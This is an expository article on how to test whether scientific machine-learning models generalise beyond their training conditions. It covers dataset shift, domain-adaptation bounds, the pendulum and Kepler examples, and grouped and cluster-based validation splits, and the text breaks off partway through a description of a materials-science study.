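# Testing Whether a Scientific Machine-Learning Model Generalises to New Regimes

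## What a claim of generalisation says

Machine learning builds a model from many examples, each pairing an input with an outcome, such as an alloy's composition with its measured strength. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are close to the recorded outcomes. Scientists now use such models to predict the properties of materials, the binding of drugs, the weather and the course of diseases, often because the alternative is a slow experiment or a simulation that needs a lot of computing.

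A model that only reproduced its training examples would be of little use, so researchers set aside part of the data as a test set and report the model's error on it. They usually choose the test set at random, called a random split, so the training and test data cover the same conditions. When the test error is low, they commonly write that the model "generalises".

"Generalisation" has two meanings in the literature. In mainstream machine learning it means good performance on unseen cases that statistically resemble the training data. Rowan (2026), in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, reserves it for accurate prediction outside the range of the training data, because scientists are used to models of that kind. For example, an engineer can design a structure from a measured stiffness without knowing how far the laboratory stretched the test sample, provided the strains stay small.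 Readers often cannot tell which meaning a writer intends, and evidence for one may not support the other at all.

### What a test score supports

For a model f, the test error is an average over n test cases, R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is the input of case i, yᵢ its true outcome and ℓ a measure of the gap between prediction and truth. Researchers use R̂ to estimate the expected error R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population that the test cases came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify this step: the test cases must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. (Weaker versions sometimes suffice.)

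The conclusion then covers only that population. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step to other datasets as a separate inference that needs its own evidence, and they show that it can be unreliable even when the datasets are similar. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by copying the original procedure, well-known models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures. The ranking of the models held, so claims about which model was better carried over, but claims about their error rates did not.

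An in-distribution test uses new cases from the same source and range of conditions as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses cases whose conditions differ systematically from those in the training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) expresses the OOD condition formally as P_tr(X,Y) ≠ P_te(X,Y), meaning that the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes differs between training and test. The survey adds that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution, so a claim of generalisation has to state which differences it covers.

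### The parts of a testable claim

A refutable claim of generalisation specifies a model, a quantity, a range of conditions, a tolerance and a baseline, which is a simpler or established method that the model has to beat. "The model generalises" omits the last four and often leaves the model unclear too, since "the model" may refer to an architecture, a trained network or a network retrained for each new task.

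Rowan's definition, simplified, requires the error |f(x) − y(x)| to stay within a tolerance τ for every x in a region R outside the training range, where the researcher chooses both τ and R. The region has to be finite because even a nearly correct model, with slightly wrong coefficients, can have errors that grow without limit as the inputs grow, so almost no model is accurate everywhere.

*In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure and Cross-Operator Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives most of the details that a claim of generalisation needs. Its model corrects a coarse simulation to match a fine one that takes more compute. In training, one parameter of the simulated equations ranged from 0.50 to 2.00. For values outside that range, the mean error was 4.39%, compared with 38.55% for the uncorrected coarse simulation. The model's error was somewhat higher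 below the range (5.01%) than above it (3.80%). These details make the claim specific enough to dispute. One objection is that the model works from a few solved examples of each new system, and in a related experiment, replacing these with examples from a different system more than tripled its error. The claim therefore holds only for systems that someone has already solved a few times.

Eulig (2026) argues in *Position* that a scientific claim must either hold across regimes (ranges of conditions under which a system behaves in a characteristic way) or state its limits explicitly. Eulig had AI coding agents look for a signal that separates two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, in a simulated detector. One agent chose the spread of the photons' arrival times and phrased its claim as general, though it had tested only one or two distances. Across the pooled runs, the spread differed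 between the two particles by about 2 to 4 nanoseconds at 20 and 25 metres from the detector, but hardly at all at 10 metres. Researchers make the same mistake and are best placed to prevent it, according to the checklist *REFORMS*.

### Three claims under one word

The weakest claim is that a model works on new cases of the same kind, such as another alloy sample from the same laboratory or another patient at the same hospital. A random split tests this. A stronger claim is that the model works on new groups within the sampled range, such as a family of molecules that is absent from the training data but has ordinary sizes and weights. Testing this takes a grouped split, which keeps whole groups of related cases out of training. The strongest claim is that the model works in conditions outside the sampled range, such as higher temperatures, faster flows or a climate with no precedent in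 the records. Testing this takes a held-out regime, which is a named range of conditions that the researchers kept out of training.

One dataset can support several of these tests, each measuring something different. In *Conditional Neural Optimal Transport for Predicting Cellular Phenotypes from Molecular Structure* (2026), a model predicts how cells change when a drug-like molecule acts on them. One split puts the same eight molecules in training and test but on different laboratory plates, so it measures whether the model can handle variation between plates. The other split tests the model on molecules that were not in the training data. Somebody choosing compounds for a new drug needs the second result and would learn almost nothing from a good score on the first.

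*MolBioKG* (2026), a system that places new drugs within a network of biomedical facts, has four graded tests. A random split leaves close chemical relatives in both the training and test sets. A scaffold split keeps together all drugs with the same molecular skeleton, and a cluster split does so for drugs with similar structural fingerprints. The last test withholds entire disease areas. It measures transfer between areas of medicine, not chemical novelty, so it is not simply a harder version of the other three, although it looks like the hardest. The split should match the claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, likewise requires test splits to withhold the factors that the claim is about. For example, new trials in the same kitchen with the same objects establish nothing about other kitchens.

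*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of models that combine physical knowledge with data to predict the wear and failure of machines, reports that most of the evidence for generalisation comes from conditions the training data already spanned, and that studies almost never target new conditions directly. The review also notes that some teams add simulated data from a wider operating range to the training set and then credit the method with success in that range, even though it is now part of the training data.

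### A pendulum fitted on small swings

A pendulum shows the gap between these claims in numbers, because physicists know the right answer. Its period T is the time of one full swing to and fro, and its amplitude α is the largest angle it reaches from the vertical. For small swings the textbook formula is T₀ = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity; amplitude does not appear. The exact period does depend on amplitude. Villarino (2012), in *The AGM Simple Pendulum*, derives it as a series, with α in radians:

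T = T₀ (1 + α²/16 + 11α⁴/3072 + …)

Suppose a researcher times thousands of swings of a one-metre pendulum, with amplitudes spread evenly between 0 and 20 degrees, and fits a model that predicts the same period for every amplitude. The best constant is the average period, 1.0025 T₀, or about 2.012 seconds. On a random split, the mean error on the test swings is about 0.2%. Lima and Arun's *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* gives the typical error of a stopwatch measurement as 0.1%, which is close to that. By the usual standard, the model generalises very well.

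| Amplitude | Exact period ÷ T₀ | Error of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| near 0° | 1.000 | +0.25% |
| 10° | 1.002 | +0.06% |
| 20° | 1.008 | −0.5% |
| 45° | 1.040 | −3.6% |
| 60° | 1.073 | −6.6% |
| 90° | 1.180 | −15.1% |

At 90 degrees the real pendulum takes 2.37 seconds, but the model still predicts 2.01. Experiment supports the exact formula behind the 2.37-second figure. Lima and Arun timed a 1.5-metre pendulum with a laser and a light sensor at amplitudes up to 90 degrees, and their measurements lay close to the exact curve.

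More test swings from the same range would have made the estimate of the mean error more precise, but would not have measured the error on larger swings. With perfect timing, the estimate is uncertain by roughly 0.01 percentage points for 100 test swings and roughly 0.0001 for a million. It converges to 0.2%, the correct mean error for swings below 20 degrees.

A researcher cannot work out from small swings alone how wrong the fitted model will be at large ones. Imagine a second pendulum whose period follows the real law up to 20 degrees and then stays at its 20-degree value for all wider swings. Below 20 degrees the two pendulums produce identical data, so any score computed from those data is the same for both, whatever the method or the number of swings. At 90 degrees, however, the fitted model's period would be 0.5% too low for the imaginary pendulum and 15% too low for the real one.

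The constant model's errors, however, drift steadily from +0.25% to −0.5% as the amplitude grows, and with precise timing this drift is enough to reject the model within its own range. Adding the α²/16 term, which Daniel Bernoulli published in the eighteenth century, cuts the mean error to about 0.001% for amplitudes below 20 degrees and the error at 90 degrees to 2.2%. But the imaginary pendulum fits Bernoulli's formula just as well below 20 degrees. The reason to trust the formula at larger amplitudes has to come from the theory of the pendulum or from a single timed swing at 90 degrees.

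Bernoulli's formula also shows why the baseline matters. The fitted constant is a small improvement on the textbook T₀, which is off by 0.25% on average below 20 degrees, but its error is about two hundred times that of Bernoulli's formula. The researcher could accurately claim that the model predicts the period of this pendulum to within 0.6% for amplitudes up to 20 degrees, slightly better than the textbook formula and far worse than Bernoulli's.

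### What can change between training and test

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y|x) is the distribution of outcomes given an input, and the subscripts tr and te denote training and test. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not: P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x) and P_tr(y|x) = P_te(y|x). In concept shift, the relation itself changes: P_tr(y|x) ≠ P_te(y|x). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) give essentially these definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, but also require P(x) to stay fixed under concept shift. They wrote the paper partly because researchers used the terms so inconsistently that one published definition of covariate shift had P(y|x) changing.

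Going from 20-degree swings to 90-degree swings is a covariate shift, because the amplitudes change but the law of the pendulum doesn't. Lengthening the rod by a fifth without recording it is a concept shift, because the same amplitudes now give periods 9.5% longer. Real changes of setting, such as moving a model from one hospital to another, tend to involve both shifts at once, a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve at the time.

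Covariate shift can be as hard to correct as concept shift, although concept shift is usually considered worse. Statisticians can partly correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the training cases that resemble the new ones. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists this reweighting among the remedies that guarantee nothing once P(y|x) has changed. But reweighting can also fail under covariate shift, as it does for the pendulum at 90 degrees. It weights each training case by P_te(x)/P_tr(x), and P_tr(x) is zero at 90 degrees because there are no training cases at that angle.

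The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift starts to fail outside the training range. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that where new inputs fall outside the region the training data cover, those data leave P(y|x) undefined, and the usual measure of concept shift can take any value. The two pendulums are an example of this. Calling the move to 90 degrees a covariate shift relies on physics that the dataset does not contain.

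### Interpolation, extrapolation and leakage

Interpolation means predicting within the range that the training data cover, and extrapolation means predicting beyond it. The boundary is obvious with one input, such as amplitude, but not with many. A common definition counts a new case as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that with more than about 100 inputs, new cases almost never lie in the hull. For points spread evenly in a d-dimensional ball, the training set needs more than about 2^(d/2)/d cases before a new one is likely to fall inside the hull, which is about 11 trillion cases at d = 100. By this definition, nearly every modern model extrapolates all the time, even when the test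 cases come from a random split of the data.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied, in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, that most test cases lie inside the convex hull of the training data in the last internal layer of typical networks, and that closeness to the training data correlates better with accuracy than hull membership does. Either way, "extrapolation" is informative only with a named condition, such as "above 800 kelvin". Combinations of conditions also need to be named, since the training data may include high temperatures and high pressures but never both together. Estimating a model's applicability domain, the set of cases for which its predictions are considered reliable, is a separate task.

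Even a well-chosen split fails if information about the test cases reaches the model or its developers during training or model selection. This is called leakage, and it breaks the independence condition that Freiesleben and Zezulka put first. The familiar form is near-duplicates on both sides of a random split. Model selection can also cause leakage. If a researcher tries ten pendulum formulas and keeps the one that does best at 90 degrees, the 90-degree swings have effectively become training data. *Physical AI* lists pretraining, fine-tuning and the choice of which saved version of a model to report as routes for leakage. Pretraining is the hardest to audit. Developers first train a foundation model on a broad body of data and then adapt it to many tasks, and that data may have included the test cases before anyone designed the test. This form of leakage is called contamination.

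### Kinds of evidence, from cheapest to most demanding

Theory needs no new data and can sometimes establish that a model's form is right or bound its error. The next tests reuse existing data through grouped splits and measures of how far each new case lies from the training set. Retraining a model with a whole regime removed takes more computing and shows failures directly, but only in regimes that somebody has already measured. Simulated systems allow broader tests because the experimenter knows the governing law and can generate any condition, but a simulation may be simpler than the real system.

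The remaining tests depend on evidence from the world. Record-breaking weather provides events more extreme than any in the training archive, and forecasters can score a model on them but have to wait for them to happen. External validation tests a finished model on data that other people collected at another place or time, so it depends on their cooperation and measurements. The prospective test is the most demanding. Researchers fix their predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, then wait or pay for the experiments.

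## What theory can and cannot guarantee outside the training data

Mathematicians can bound a model's error in a new regime using its error in the training regime, but only if they assume something about the new regime. The main theorems make different assumptions, but in nearly every case a researcher could check the assumption only by making measurements in the new regime.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

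Most later theory starts from a result that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for yes-or-no predictions. Their example is a spam filter that learns from one group of users' email and then has to work for a new user. They call the old conditions the source domain, S, and the new ones the target domain, T. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the share of wrong predictions that a model h makes in each domain, and let H be the class of models that the researcher chooses from. Apart from a term that shrinks as the samples grow, every model in H satisfies

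ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

An ordinary test set estimates the source error ε_S(h).

Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases. The distance d(S,T) between the two domains is twice the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs of models in H. Estimating it doesn't require outcomes. The researcher trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better it does, the larger the estimated distance.

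The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single model in H can achieve on the two domains. If h* is the model that achieves it, then λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

The proof has three steps. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of the distance, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most ½ d(S,T). In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

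λ is the sum of two error rates, one of them in the new regime, so nobody can estimate it without outcomes from that regime, which the bound was meant to make unnecessary. Researchers usually assume that λ is small. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a related bound, says that the corresponding term cannot be controlled or estimated, and neglects it in practice.

Even λ = 0 may not guarantee a low target error when the new regime lies wholly outside the old one. Suppose a model has to predict whether a pendulum's period is more than 1% longer than the small-swing formula gives. The true answer is yes above about 23 degrees. Let H contain every rule of the form "yes above a degrees", and let the training swings all be below 20 degrees and the new ones between 45 and 90. The rule with a = 23 is perfect in both domains, so λ is zero. Any rule with a between 20 and 90 also has zero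 source error. But the rules a = 0 and a = 20 disagree on every training swing and on none of the new ones, so ½ d(S,T) is 1, and the bound allows a target error of up to 100%. The rule with a = 90 reaches that limit, because it fits the training data perfectly and gets every new swing wrong.

The distance depends on the class H as well as on the data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates this with two mixed samples that a non-linear classifier can separate but a linear one cannot, so the same data are close for the linear class and far apart for the non-linear one. Restricting H can therefore shrink the distance, but a smaller class is less likely to contain a model that does well in both domains, so λ tends to grow. The survey also gives a version of the bound for continuous outcomes such as strength or temperature. This version measures disagreement by how far apart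 two models' predictions are, and it keeps a term like λ that depends on target outcomes.

### Reweighting the training cases

Under covariate shift, weighting each example's error by P_te(x)/P_tr(x) gives an estimate of the error on the new distribution using data from the training distribution alone. P_tr(x) cancels, so the weighted average error over the training distribution equals the plain average over the new one.

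How well reweighting works depends on how many training cases resemble the new ones. Suppose the training data are 1,000 timed pendulum swings, 900 below 10 degrees and 100 between 10 and 20, and the new application has half its swings in each band. The smaller swings each get a weight of 0.56 and the larger ones a weight of 5. By the standard formula for weighted samples, (Σw)²/Σw², the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 360 unweighted swings. If only one of the 1,000 swings had been above 10 degrees, it would carry half the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about four.

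If the data include no swings above 10 degrees, reweighting still returns a number, but that number covers only the new swings below 10 degrees. The researcher could not tell from the calculation that half of the application is missing.

Even covariate shift does not guarantee that a model can be adapted to a new domain. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered three assumptions: that the inputs in the two domains are similar, that some model in H does well in both, and that the change is a covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two fails, the other assumptions do not guarantee success for any algorithm that has no outcomes from the target domain. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly worsens it on the other.

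Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how to combine many source cases with a few labelled cases from the new regime (the target). Once the number of target cases passes a threshold, which is lower when the domains are further apart, the best strategy under their bound is to ignore the source data. Unlabelled target inputs can help too, but Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

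### Two functions that agree where the data are

The two pendulums illustrated the simplest obstacle to a general guarantee, and two formulas make it easier to measure. Suppose f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01·exp(10(x−1)), and all the measurements have x between 0 and 1.

| x | Gap between f and g |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00007 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 1.3 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 220 |

If the measurements are accurate to about 0.1, both functions fit them equally well. If the true function is g, a model that has learned f will be off by 220 at x = 2.

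*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit of this kind. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between two candidate laws on the training window, n the number of measurements and σ the size of the random noise. No method of choosing between the two laws, including cross-validation, can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ) of picking the true one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For f and g, with measurements spread evenly over the window, ε is about 0.0022. If σ is 0.1, 100 measurements can guarantee at most a 54% chance of choosing correctly, and guaranteeing 95% takes at least 21,600. A single measurement at x = 1.3 tells f and g apart as well as about 8,000 measurements inside the window.

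Collecting more data inside the window rules out this g but not others like it. For example, the function x + 0.000001·exp(20(x−1)) differs from x by at most a millionth on the window but by about 485 at x = 2.

So the modeller has to supply the information that picks out the right law. Aguilar and colleagues show this with the function sin(x). They trained a neural network on x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. A network with x as its input had a mean error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An otherwise identical network with sin x and cos x as its inputs had a mean error of 0.3% in both ranges, but one of those inputs was already the answer. If the true law had been the ninth-degree polynomial that approximates the sine to within about 1% inside the training range, the second network's predictions outside that range would have been 99.8% off.

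These data had no noise, so the probability limit does not apply, and the data were sufficient in principle to distinguish the two laws. The first network failed because of how it extrapolates, and its low error inside the window did not reveal this. In another of their experiments, a model with a frequency 10% too low had a smaller error inside the window than the correct model (0.004 against 0.008) but an error about 30 times larger outside it.

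Their test on real data uses Kepler's third law, which gives a planet's orbital period from its distance to its star and the star's mass. They trained on 1,881 known exoplanets that orbit their stars at less than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested on 481 that orbit further out.

| Model | Error on nearer planets | Error on farther planets |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, raw inputs | 6.9% | 79.0% |
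| Neural network, logarithms | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Straight-line fit, logarithms | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Kepler's law becomes a straight line when its variables are put in logarithms, and the straight-line fit recovered an exponent of 1.493 for distance, against a true value of 1.5. Taking logarithms was not enough for the neural network to extrapolate correctly, because it does not continue a straight line outside the training data. The experiment supports the claim that a model with the right form extrapolates, but the modellers already knew the right form. Where several forms are plausible, they recommend scoring them on a strip of data just beyond the training window. In 300 trials with the sine function, this picked the correct form every time, while cross-validation inside the window picked it 81% of the time. The method still requires some data from outside the window, extending far enough for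 the candidates' predictions to differ clearly.

### Behaviour in regions a system never visited

The same problem arises for models that learn how a system changes over time. Many systems can settle into one of several long-run behaviours, called attractors, as when a neuron either rests or fires repeatedly. The set of starting states that lead to a given attractor is its basin of attraction, and a recording often covers only one basin.

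Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, considered models that can represent any smooth law of motion but are trained on data from only some of a system's basins of attraction. They proved that infinitely many laws reproduce the observed basins perfectly but have an error above some fixed amount elsewhere. This holds for any training loss function, and recording more data from the same basins does not help.

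They also proved that if the researcher knows the law is a combination of terms from a given list, such as x, y, xy and x³, a single trajectory is usually enough to determine every coefficient, and the model is then correct in every basin. The exceptions are trajectories that satisfy an algebraic equation in those terms. The list must include every term in the law, though. For the Duffing oscillator, a standard example of a system with two stable states, the method recovered the whole system when the list included the cubic terms, but its result was at best correct locally without them.

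Göring and colleagues then trained three kinds of flexible model on one basin of the same oscillator, 50 times each. All three matched the basin they were trained on and failed on the other, although the same architectures learned both basins when given data from both. The researchers also took models that were already correct everywhere and continued training them on one basin only. The error on the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error on the training basin hardly changed, so the training procedure moved the models away from a correct solution. Such failures are also common in tests of learned simulators on other systems with known laws.

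### What strong smoothness assumptions buy

Extrapolation often works better in practice than bounds like that of Ben-David and colleagues suggest. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, point out that such bounds add a distance between the training and test distributions to the training error, and that more data does not reduce this distance. In their experiments, the error outside the training range kept falling as they added training data.

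They replace the added distance with an amplification factor. To find the factor for a class of models, take every pair of models in the class and divide their largest gap in the new region by their root-mean-square gap in the training region. The factor is the largest of these ratios. If it is modest, a small error inside the training range guarantees a small error outside it. For the functions f and g above, the ratio is about 100,000, so no class that contains both can have a useful guarantee at x = 2.

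Their theorems limit the factor by assuming that the true function is holomorphic, which means that it equals its power series near every point, even when the inputs are complex numbers. That assumption alone is not enough, since f and g are both holomorphic everywhere, so the theorems also cap the size of the function over a region of complex inputs that extends beyond the training range. Under these assumptions, the worst error in the new region falls as a power of the number of training cases, for any distribution of test cases within that region.

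How far the region extends depends on where the function breaks down. With one input and training data between −1 and 1, a function such as 1/(x+3), which becomes infinite at x = −3, can be extrapolated to any range short of ±3. With many inputs, the guaranteed region is much smaller. One test function is a product of 32 terms of this kind, the first of which also breaks down at −3, and the theory guarantees convergence for it only up to 34% beyond the training range. By the theory's formula, cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes about 280 times as much data at 10% beyond the range, and about 6 million times as much at 20% beyond. Polynomial fits to this function did better than the guarantee and still converged at 80% beyond the range, but results on one function are weak evidence about the worst case in the class.

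The guarantees from Adcock and colleagues don't cover the many scientific problems that are not holomorphic, such as modelling a material whose properties change abruptly when it melts. Their theoretical method also requires the researcher to know the extent of the new region in advance, and it is generally impractical to compute. The neural networks in the theorems are special constructions whose weights can take only certain fixed values. The ordinary networks in their experiments needed no knowledge of the new region. For a six-input model of an electrical circuit, the error fell as the number of cases to the power −0.40 inside the training range and −0.19 at 30% beyond it. Why ordinary networks generalise in this way is an open question.

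More seriously, a researcher cannot check the assumptions from the training data. The method can be used without knowing how smooth the function is, but the guarantee applies only if the function is smooth enough. This smoothness assumption plays the same role as λ in the older bound. Its advantage is that smoothness sometimes follows from known physics, since mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many families of differential equations depend holomorphically on their parameters. Where such a proof exists, the equations, rather than the data, justify the smoothness assumption.

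### Why the convex hull is a poor definition of extrapolation

All of this assumes that "outside the training data" has a clear meaning. By the convex-hull definition, nearly every new case is outside when the model has many input variables, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius, so a new point is almost always further out than its neighbours in some direction.

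This also applies to real data, even though images or molecules vary in far fewer ways than their number of inputs suggests. Balestriero and colleagues tested points along a single curve, which has only one degree of freedom, and found the same result. The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, and a curve can wind through all of the available dimensions. They also looked at the 512 internal features that a trained image network computes. With 10 of these features, chosen at random, about 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

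Bonnasse-Gahot got the opposite answer for similar networks by using a second network to compress the internal activity into a few coordinates before computing the hull. The same test case can therefore be interpolation or extrapolation, depending on the coordinates. Because a model can predict ordinary test images well in either case, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a model generalises.

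The convex-hull definition of extrapolation can also fail in two dimensions. With sin x and cos x as inputs, every case lies on a circle, and no point on a circle is inside the convex hull of other points on it. By this definition, the network that predicted the sine almost perfectly was extrapolating on every new test case, including those from its training window. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses a similar two-dimensional example to show that even a test on cases from the training distribution can require extrapolation in this sense.

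A definition that puts nearly every test case outside the convex hull of the training data cannot distinguish a random split from a held-out regime. The hull also includes any gaps in the data, so the definition can count a case as interpolation even when no training case is close to it. For example, if a researcher has timed pendulum swings only below 20 degrees and above 80, a 50-degree swing lies inside the hull. The distance to the nearest training case would reveal this gap.

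## Holding out whole groups of existing data

Most of the guarantees in the previous section needed information that only measurements from the new regime can supply, but existing datasets often contain a partial substitute. For example, if a database of 100,000 materials includes several thousand that contain fluorine, a researcher can train a model on the rest and check its predictions for the fluorine compounds without any new experiments. Whether this test is much stricter than a random split depends on what remains in the training data. In a study of more than 700 such tests, even simple models passed most of them.

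### How to build a grouped split

The researcher first chooses groups that match the claim, such as elements for a claim about new elements. One group becomes the test set, and the researcher divides the others into training data and a validation set for choosing settings such as model size. The researcher then runs the model on the test group once. Repeating this with each group in turn gives one score per group. A paper should report every score, because an average over dozens of elements can hide two or three on which the model fails badly.

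Six kinds of group are common, and each leaves something in the training data that can make the test easier than it looks.

| Test group | How to build it | What may remain in training |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical element | Take every material that contains it | Compounds of chemically similar elements |
| A crystal symmetry | Take every crystal in one symmetry class | Slightly distorted versions in another class |
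| A molecular scaffold | Strip molecules to their rings and linkers, and keep identical skeletons together | Skeletons that differ by one atom |
| A cluster | Let an algorithm group cases with similar inputs | Cases just across the cluster's edge |
| Extreme property values | Take the cases with the rarest outcomes | Similar molecules with ordinary values |
| A region | Divide the map into blocks | Places just across the block's border |

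A material can belong to several of these groups. Iron oxide is in the test set when the researcher leaves out either iron or oxygen, so each element is a separate task with its own training run.

High-entropy alloys combine several metals in similar proportions, and their datasets often contain families whose members differ by a few per cent of one metal. *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale* (2026), a review, recommends keeping each family on the same side of the split or, more strictly, leaving out an entire alloy system. Relaxing a strict split even slightly can change the result a lot. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* (2026) tested a pretrained model of the forces between atoms on molybdenum alloys, leaving out one added element at a time. The mean energy error was 77 meV per atom when the fine-tuning data excluded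 the element and 20 when they allowed partial exposure to it. Leaving chromium out of the average, because the model did badly on it even with partial exposure, gives errors of about 80 and 11. Even the strict split removes the element only from fine-tuning, so the pretraining data could still contaminate the test.

### Keeping the test group out of model selection

A held-out group stops being a fair test once researchers use it to choose between models, because the chosen model's score is partly due to luck, as with the ten pendulum formulas in the first section.

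In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck can contribute. They had AI agents try to improve models for 36 molecular properties, most of them relevant to drug development, such as how quickly the liver breaks a compound down. In each search, the agents could change only one of three things: how the program describes a molecule, the model's code, or the training data, to which they could add outside measurements. After every attempt, the agents received a score on a validation set split by scaffold. The researchers then froze the best version from each search, retrained it and scored it once on test molecules whose measured values the agents had never read.

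In one of the three benchmark collections, the best code change improved the validation scores by 4.1% on average but the test scores by only 0.3%. In a second collection, outside data improved the validation scores by 2.2% but made the test scores 1.9% worse. Ning and colleagues think the first gain shrank because the search had picked the luckiest of many trials, and the second reversed because the outside data came from a different distribution. Code changes still improved the test scores in the second collection by 4.2%. The outside data also had to be checked for leakage, since some of the files the agents found contained between 64% and 89% of the test molecules.

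The validation set should also consist of whole groups. Choosing settings on a random sample of the training data favours those that interpolate well, which may be wrong for the test group. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) reports that models with good in-distribution scores do not reliably have good out-of-distribution scores, and that how strongly the two are related depends on how the data are split. It recommends choosing models with a test that matches the intended use.

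### Leave-one-cluster-out validation

Sometimes no obvious label defines the groups. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) proposed leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, which uses an algorithm to find them. They were concerned that materials datasets contain many variants of a few parent compounds. A random split puts some variants of each parent in the training set, and the model can then look up an approximate answer for the others.

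The researcher first puts all input features on a common scale, then uses the k-means algorithm to sort the materials into k clusters with similar inputs. The researcher leaves out each cluster in turn, trains the model on the others and uses it to predict the one left out. Because the right number of clusters is unknown, Meredig and colleagues repeated this for every k from 2 to 10 and reported the median.

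They compared a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a baseline that copies the value of the most similar training case and so cannot extrapolate. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values.

| Dataset | Random forest, random split | Random forest, clusters left out | Copying the nearest case, random split | Copying the nearest case, clusters left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
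| Superconductors | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Thermoelectric materials | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Steel fatigue strength | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

On steel, the copying baseline came within 0.03 of the random forest in the random split, which suggests that the split mostly tested recall of near neighbours. On superconductors, the baseline beat the random forest when whole clusters were held out.

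Yttrium barium copper oxide illustrates the difference. It belongs to the cuprates, the family with the highest superconducting temperatures in the dataset. When Meredig and colleagues removed only this compound from the training data, the model correctly predicted a very high temperature for it. When they removed its whole cluster, the model predicted a below-average temperature. Anyone using that second model to screen candidates before the cuprates were discovered would have discarded the best one. The researchers did not conclude that such models are useless for discovery. In earlier work by some of them, a search that ran each new experiment where the model was most uncertain found the cuprates in fewer experiments than an unguided search.

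The method's main weakness is that its result depends on k. On artificial data with three tight clusters, the score dropped sharply when k was 3. For steel, the standard deviation across values of k was 0.37, larger than the median of 0.24. A paper that reports one value of k could therefore look much better or worse than another just because it used a different k.

### Seven hundred held-out tasks in materials science

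Models usually performed much worse on a cluster left out of training, and many researchers assumed the same would happen with a left-out element or crystal symmetry. Li, Rubungo and colleagues tested this assumption on a large scale in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024; published in *Communications Materials* in 2025).

They used three public databases of calculated properties: JARVIS (about 76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million). The main quantity to predict was formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They left out, in turn, every material containing a given element, any element from a given row of the periodic table (a period), or any element from a given column (a group). They did the same for crystal symmetry at three levels of detail: space groups, the broader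 point groups, and the seven crystal systems, such as cubic. After they dropped tasks with fewer than 200 test materials, more than 700 tasks remained.

Li and colleagues trained three neural networks and two models that combine decision trees. The tree-based models, random forest and XGBoost, use 273 hand-designed descriptors of composition and structure. XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Among the neural networks, GMP starts from the electron density, ALIGNN from a graph of the atoms and their bonds, and LLM-Prop, a language model, from a text description of the crystal.

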